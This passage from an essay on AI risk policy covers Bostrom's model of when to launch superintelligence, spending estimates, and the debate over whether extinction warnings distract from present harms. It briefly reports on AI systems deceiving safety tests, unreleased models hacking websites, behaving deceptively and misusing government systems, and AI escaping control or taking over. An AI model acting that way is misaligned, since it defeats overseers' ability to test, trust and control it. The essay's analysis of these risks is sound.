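Shulman and Thornley want governments to use this argument instead of the longtermist one. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by people alive now is justified. A government that acted on this view might cut pensions and medical care to build underground refuges whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon remove it. By contrast, on the figures above, the US should pay up to about $5 trillion to lower the risk by one percentage point. Shulman and Thornley think their approach would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy.

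The argument doesn't imply that the foundation should fund its control project. If the project saves 80 people now alive, it costs $12,500 per life. That is a bargain for a government that values each citizen's life at $7 million, but a donor can save a life with bednets for $4,000. Scott Alexander uses a similar benchmark in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He values a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world at about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through the most effective charities. He thinks $30 million spent on existential risk should reduce the risk by much more than that. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it would reduce the risk by only 0.3 in a million.

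In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a conclusion about public spending similar to Shulman and Thornley's. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000. He concludes that in most of his scenarios the US should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. In his main scenario, the optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade.

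That figure looks far too high on his own assumptions. Spending that much would cost each person about $134,000 over the decade, but in the model it would cut the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. On the same assumptions, spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.5%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so someone who trusts those answers can still accept his more modest conclusion.

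### The cost of waiting

Longtermists and thoughtful people who ignore the far future can disagree sharply about when to launch a superintelligence, though Alexander thinks the two groups rarely disagree in practice.

In the last section of his 2003 paper, Bostrom asked what utilitarians should do if they see no value in creating extra people. He first considered the case in which nobody alive at the time would live to see humanity settle the stars. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive. Bostrom thought this would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

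But he also thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below about 1%. A 1% chance of living for a million years adds 10,000 years to a person's life expectancy, 250 times as much as the 40 years. If those extra years keep their value, existing people have a very large stake in living until life extension arrives. A total utilitarian should always put safety before speed, but someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the technology arrives.

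*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this conflict in several ways. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so never launching a superintelligence isn't safe for people alive today either. Some critics instead compare building it to playing Russian roulette.

### Launching now or never

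The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

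(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, which is 97%.

The limit depends on how much longer and better life would become. If people gained only 20 years, they would have 60 left, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, they would be worth 120 ordinary years, and the limit would be 67%. A gain of one year would justify a risk of only about 2%.

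The prospect of living 1,400 years hardly changes how the control project compares with bednets. If a successful launch lets everyone live that long, a child whom a bednet saves from malaria could live that long too.

### Accepting risk for money or for longer life

Bostrom's 97% depends on longer life, and greater wealth alone would justify far less risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first considers an AI that only makes people richer. It raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% risk of killing everyone. In the US, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so a 1% risk of death is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain. If the risk is 2% a year, the equivalent loss is 12%, and people should turn the AI off at once.

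Even at 1% a year, they should stop once they are rich enough that more money isn't worth the risk. They reach that point sooner if extra consumption loses value more quickly, which the Ramsey rule represents as a higher η.

| η | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When η is 2 or more, wealth can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk.

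People would accept more risk from AI if it also helped them live longer, because a longer life directly offsets a risk of death. Jones finds that even people with η = 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI cut death rates in half. Bostrom's simpler rule puts the acceptable risk at 50%, since halving the death rate doubles the years a person has left. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great wealth but no cure for aging should therefore want much more caution than Bostrom's main example suggests.

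### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. A delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

Take 1,000 people who each have a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of killing everyone. If it happens now, 800 of the 1,000 survive on average. After a year's delay, only 975 are still alive, and for 800 of them to survive the launch, the risk must have fallen to about 18%. So waiting pays while the risk falls by more than about 2 percentage points a year. (The exact figure is 1.9, because the year of waiting is also a year of life.)

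When the risk is high, a smaller yearly fall in risk justifies waiting, because a launch would save fewer people. At a 50% risk, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by about 1.25 percentage points a year, and at 80%, a fall of half a point a year is enough.

In Bostrom's full timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
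|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. A long delay is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, and it usually gains too little if safety barely improves. Christiano's coin flip concerned a takeover, which people might survive. If it instead meant a 50% chance that everyone dies, and safety work removed a tenth of the risk each year, people alive now should want to wait more than nine years.

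Under the model, the best time to launch comes before a launch is safe. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, that time is as soon as the risk reaches 19%, when a launch would cause 1.5 billion deaths in expectation.

Timing results like these are easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses, but an August 2025 correction reported that a coding error had caused the analysis to miss some cases in which pausing was best.

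### Discounting, risk aversion and the worse off

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. In the earlier example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay was eight months. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the distant centuries lose most of their value, and the best delay grows to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. Impatience then favors launching sooner, because people don't want to put off the better years. But no improvement in quality would justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because people would do better to wait for a greater chance of reaching that life.

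Accounting for risk aversion makes some delay worthwhile again. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, so an extra year probably matters less to someone who already has a thousand. Bostrom uses a health economics estimate that doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, which puts the best delay at about a year.

People also differ in how much delay is in their interest. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the coming year should accept a year's delay only if it would lower the 20% risk by about 9 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, with a 0.07% chance of dying, the risk would hardly need to fall at all. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose if the launch fails. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worse off, as many people think policy should, favors an earlier launch. Jones's model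 has a similar implication, because extra consumption matters most to the poor and so justifies a larger risk for them.

The opposite follows if about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. The old would then gain little from a launch, while the young could lose a great deal. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because the hospital patients over 80 would give up hardly any time in exchange for excellent health.

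### A pause before the launch

Safety work might speed up once developers have the finished system, because they could run it in confinement, study how it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development to start the pause sooner.

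Tests could help developers decide how long the pause should last. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%. If it passes two tests, the probability that it has the lower risk rises from 50% to 96%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, that probability rises only to 56%. These tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a serious risk from one twice as high. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures.

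All this assumes the test results are accurate. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a system clever enough to recognize a test could deceive the people running it. A superintelligence would be better at this than any earlier system, so a pass would be weaker evidence in its case, even though more would be at stake.

A badly designed pause could also do harm. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret military programs or less cooperative countries, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says current leads are a few months, which is much shorter than many of the delays that are optimal under his formula.

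### Whether living people would choose this

Bostrom does not endorse the model as his overall view. He told readers online that counting only existing people might be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also writes in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this too convenient, since Bostrom can disown the conclusion whenever someone objects to it while policymakers still hear a call to hurry. Häggström has a point about the presentation, because the paper's conclusions state the comparison with surgery as a general truth about superintelligence, and readers could easily miss that it depends on leaving out future generations.

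Häggström also objects that people alive today care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That argument works for concern among people who already exist, but no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to survive, which always favors caution.

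Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait before launching advanced AI. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, as one of Bostrom's online critics proposed. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and nobody discounts the future, they should wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. Bostrom replied to such critics that governments do far more for their present citizens than for distant generations. This is true, but a government could put its present citizens first and still give humanity's survival that much weight.

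Average life expectancy can also rise when most people die. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his model can stand for the share of the population that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 96% of people and give each of the others 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would pass his first test even though it killed 7.7 billion people. Risk aversion at Bostrom's usual setting lowers the highest acceptable share of deaths only from 97% to 93%. If nobody knew who would survive, each person could expect to gain 16 years, so a contractualist who compares prospects *ex ante* might have to accept the launch, while one who considers the people who actually die would not.

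The same problem arises if only some people get the treatment. If a tenth of humanity received it and everyone else lived as before, a launch would raise the average as long as the risk was below 77%. The other nine-tenths would face that risk and gain nothing. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, but a lasting AI regime might keep people alive in misery for centuries.

Critics add that medicine might defeat aging without superintelligence, and that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. He agrees that the prospect of such medicine would be a reason to wait. In his example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But he thinks progress in this kind of medicine has been slow so far.

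The comparison with surgery raises the question of consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult, even if the operation would probably extend the patient's life. Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström thinks a company should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches a superintelligence. He doesn't require unanimity, because giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any large project. He also wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

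People who consented to the risk of one AI launch would not have consented to the risk of the next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If a company accepted a 2% risk with each new model, the total risk would pass 50% after 35 releases.

A majority vote would still leave some people with a complaint. Suppose most voters choose to wait ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in that time, including some who would have accepted the risk of launching sooner. They would have lost a chance of treatment because other people were more cautious. But their complaint is weaker than that of people who voted to wait and were killed by a launch that went ahead anyway, because those who died during the delay would have died of illnesses they already faced.

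## Whether attention to extinction risk draws attention from present harms

The foundation has to choose between its two applicants because it has only one grant to give. Many critics make a broader claim, that talk of extinction itself draws attention away from the people AI is already harming. The claim takes three forms:

- **Public concern.** People who hear warnings about extinction worry less about bias, job loss or bad advice than they otherwise would.
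- **Money and research.** Funders and researchers do less about present harms than they would if nobody worried about extinction.
- **Law.** Legislators and regulators make or enforce fewer rules against present harms for the same reason.

Each form of the distraction claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. If research on controlling superintelligence gets a hundred times as much money as research on bias, that may be a bad split, but it shows distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias.

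### Who makes the claim

The complaint that attention to extinction risk draws attention from present harms predates ChatGPT. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. The billionaire could promote thinkers who worry about the distant harms to keep governments from regulating the present ones.

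The best-known argument that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It appeared soon after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The editorial added that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

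AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people, took a similar position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say the group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to calculations that give extinction so much weight that no present harm could outweigh it. This fairly describes strong longtermism, but not everyone who warns about extinction. Christiano, for example, fears a takeover within three years, and that fear doesn't depend on calculations about future generations.

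The claim that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made the claim in his title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing.

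Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of extinction warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is powerful and put in billions more. He grants that many people at these companies sincerely believe the warnings. Loi and his coauthors explain that the companies might welcome them anyway, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. But governments might also believe the warnings and restrict the companies before anything terrible happens. Several of the states suing OpenAI want courts to impose such restrictions.

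The warnings could still be true even if the companies do gain. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls popular longtermism a mix of absurd ideas and expresses distrust of its prominence in the AI world, but says this doesn't show that AI is fine.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial by citing a rule from safety engineering that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

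Because an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, compared with the seven who died on *Challenger*, Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. The 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use as a cautious estimate for AI is 10,000 times higher. Critics who want to set the AI risk aside would have to show that it is far lower than 0.1%, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to do so.

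This is a strong argument for assessing the risk seriously, but it doesn't refute the distraction claim. A hospital can be right to prepare for a rare epidemic and still take too many nurses off its wards to do it. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks this is a reason for people to work on near and distant risks together.

### An experiment on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

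The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three of the groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated possible outcomes on three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of the harm within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

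| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

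The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but six of the seven rose or hardly changed. The seventh, in the second study, fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study didn't reproduce this fall. Half of the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so an effect only in Britain remains possible.

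In the third study, people in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that immediate harms worry people more. That seems right, though people may rate biased software as more likely than extinction only because biased software already exists.

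Reading a few headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for months of news coverage. The rating scales also let participants raise their concern about one harm without lowering it for another, whereas legislators must divide limited money and time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

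### Money and research

The two concerns have received very different amounts of funding. Loi and his coauthors report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, received more than $600 million. By comparison, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute, DAIR.

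But both grants came after the surge of attention to extinction that spring and were larger per year than the grants the same foundation had made in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. So the early evidence shows a large funding gap but no decline in funding for work on present harms. Two organizations are a small sample, though, and foundations can take more than a year to change their priorities.

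It is also unclear what the safety money would otherwise have funded. A donor who funds AI safety for its expected value might, if they stopped believing in that value, give to malaria bednets instead, which would not help research on bias. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) lists the diversion of funding and policy attention among the dangers of existential-risk narratives, but AI critics do not usually complain that money is being diverted from malaria prevention.

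Work on extinction risk and work on present harms probably compete more closely for researchers. Loi and his coauthors suggest that when work on existential risk takes a large share of alignment funding, researchers may neglect problems such as chatbots that manipulate users' emotions. This is plausible because the same people could often study either. To test it, someone would have to follow particular laboratories and funders over several years and record what they stopped doing.

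### Law

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk shape what governments pay attention to and which rules they consider. For example, at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, while the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. Loi and his coauthors also note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that any law against present harms failed as a result.

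Other evidence counts against the claim that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same autumn as the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as extreme risks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has since said that he was wrong and that people working on safety and people working on ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since the order. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at existential risk, but the governor vetoed it.

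American state legislators seem to have hardly thought about extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with academic papers on how people use computers. It found that 48% of the papers discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones, but none of the reports did. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. The study appeared in July 2026, before Coxon's resignation, so legislators' priorities may have changed since.

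Laws against present harms can also weaken for reasons unrelated to extinction. Colorado had passed a law against AI bias in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026, a federal court blocked the state from enforcing it during a constitutional challenge, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. In May, the legislature replaced it with a version that takes effect in January 2027. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on such laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. President Trump had ordered the statement, which the FTC's notice says concerns state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The federal government's stated objection was therefore about truthfulness, not more urgent dangers.

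### Measures that serve both concerns

The FTC's investigation of AI companies could also help with both kinds of harm. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in summer 2026 and that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The same documents could show whether a company misled its customers and whether it is losing control of its systems.

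Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. However, the agency's powers suit present harms better than catastrophic ones, because they cover practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, and a company that openly disclosed a catastrophic risk would not be deceiving consumers about it.

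Other measures also serve both concerns, though usually not equally well:

| Measure | Present harms | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows regulators which products injure people | Gives early warning of systems that evade control |
| Outside testing | Finds dangerous advice and bias before release | Finds dangerous abilities and deception before release |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Penalizes smaller accidents that could lead to larger ones |
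| Research grants | Pay for one project at the expense of another | The same |
| Slower development | Gives workers and regulators time to adapt, but delays new medicines | Gives researchers time to make systems safer |

Whether incident reporting helps address both extinction risk and present harms depends on what counts as an incident. Curi reports that a federal task force co-led by the FTC's chairman announced in October that companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had misused government systems. If the rule covers only events like that one, it will not apply when a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop taking medicine.

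Outside testing has a similar limit. A law that gives independent testers access to unreleased models helps everyone, but a doctor who can judge medical advice may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Regulators would need to pay for both kinds of expertise.

Liability works best when someone is left to sue and the company can pay. At $7 million per life, the figure Shulman and Thornley use, eight billion deaths would cost $56 quadrillion. No company could pay that, and no courts would remain to order payment. Lawsuits can therefore deter an AI takeover only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller failures such as the attack on Hugging Face.

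### Measures that conflict

The conflict between work on extinction risk and work on present harms is most direct in grantmaking, since a foundation can't spend the same $1 million on both. Some projects reduce the conflict by serving both purposes. For example, a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its user would help a patient who gets bad advice, and it would help researchers test a superintelligence. A donor who cares about both kinds of harm has reason to look for such projects, but they may be less useful for either purpose than the best project designed for that purpose alone.

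Slowing AI development involves a different conflict, mainly between providing present benefits and reducing both present and future harms. A slowdown would often help with present harms, because workers would have longer to retrain and regulators could catch up. It would hurt people waiting for AI's benefits, especially the patients in Bostrom's argument for speed.

How much a delay in AI development would harm patients depends on what is holding medicine back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose that AI systems already suggest 300 promising drugs a year and hospitals can test only 100. Pausing the development of more capable AI for a year might then delay few treatments, because most of the drugs would be waiting for a trial anyway. If reforms cut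 a trial from eight years to six, patients would get each new drug two years sooner, even if AI progressed no faster.

The figures are invented. More capable AI might also choose better drugs to test or replace some trials with simulations, and a superintelligence that could cure aging might save far more people than any reform of trials. But a government could reduce the conflict by limiting the most dangerous general systems while letting hospitals keep using and improving medical ones.

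### Proposals for common ground

People can support the same measure for different reasons. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers focused on near-term concerns and those focused on long-term ones seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal scholarship. They would cooperate on particular policies without first settling why those policies matter. For example, a longtermist and a consumer lawyer could draft the same rule on incident reporting. Such an agreement may break down over a policy that one side's reasons support and the other's don't, such as a long pause in AI development.

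Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 that people should keep the assessment of a particular risk separate from the politics of risk. A critic who thinks AI companies benefit from warnings about extinction is making a political point, and still has to consider whether the warnings are true. Similarly, a safety researcher who dislikes the politics of people working on bias still has to consider whether their work is sound before dismissing it.

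Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, find that people focused on extinction risk and people focused on present harms both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. They trace much of the remaining conflict to different estimates of how likely AI is to escape control. If that is right, arguing about distraction will rarely change anyone's mind, because people who think the risk is negligible will regard any attention to it as wasted. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* avoids this problem by combining both kinds of harm in one case against AI companies.

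The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between present harms and existential risks. She distinguishes decisive existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. On this view, work on present harms would also address existential risk.

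Loi and his coauthors describe a similar path, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, countries stop cooperating, and humanity can no longer deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they say it needs more research. If each of the three steps had a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the sequence would have a probability of 0.1%, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI. But it would leave humanity less able to protect itself, which is not yet a catastrophe. Funding work on bias for this reason would also require evidence that the work makes the sequence less likely.

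Kapoor and his coauthors instead group opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the slow human and organizational changes that limit its effects. Many AI executives take only the first seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others take only the second seriously and try to protect existing professions and rules from change. Kapoor and his coauthors want to take both seriously, and they have founded a research organization, STABL, to do so.

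They favor a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected against criminals, faulty software and a hostile AI system. Resilience would help most against the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes, and much less against the takeover Yampolskiy fears, because a takeover would leave no chance to try again.
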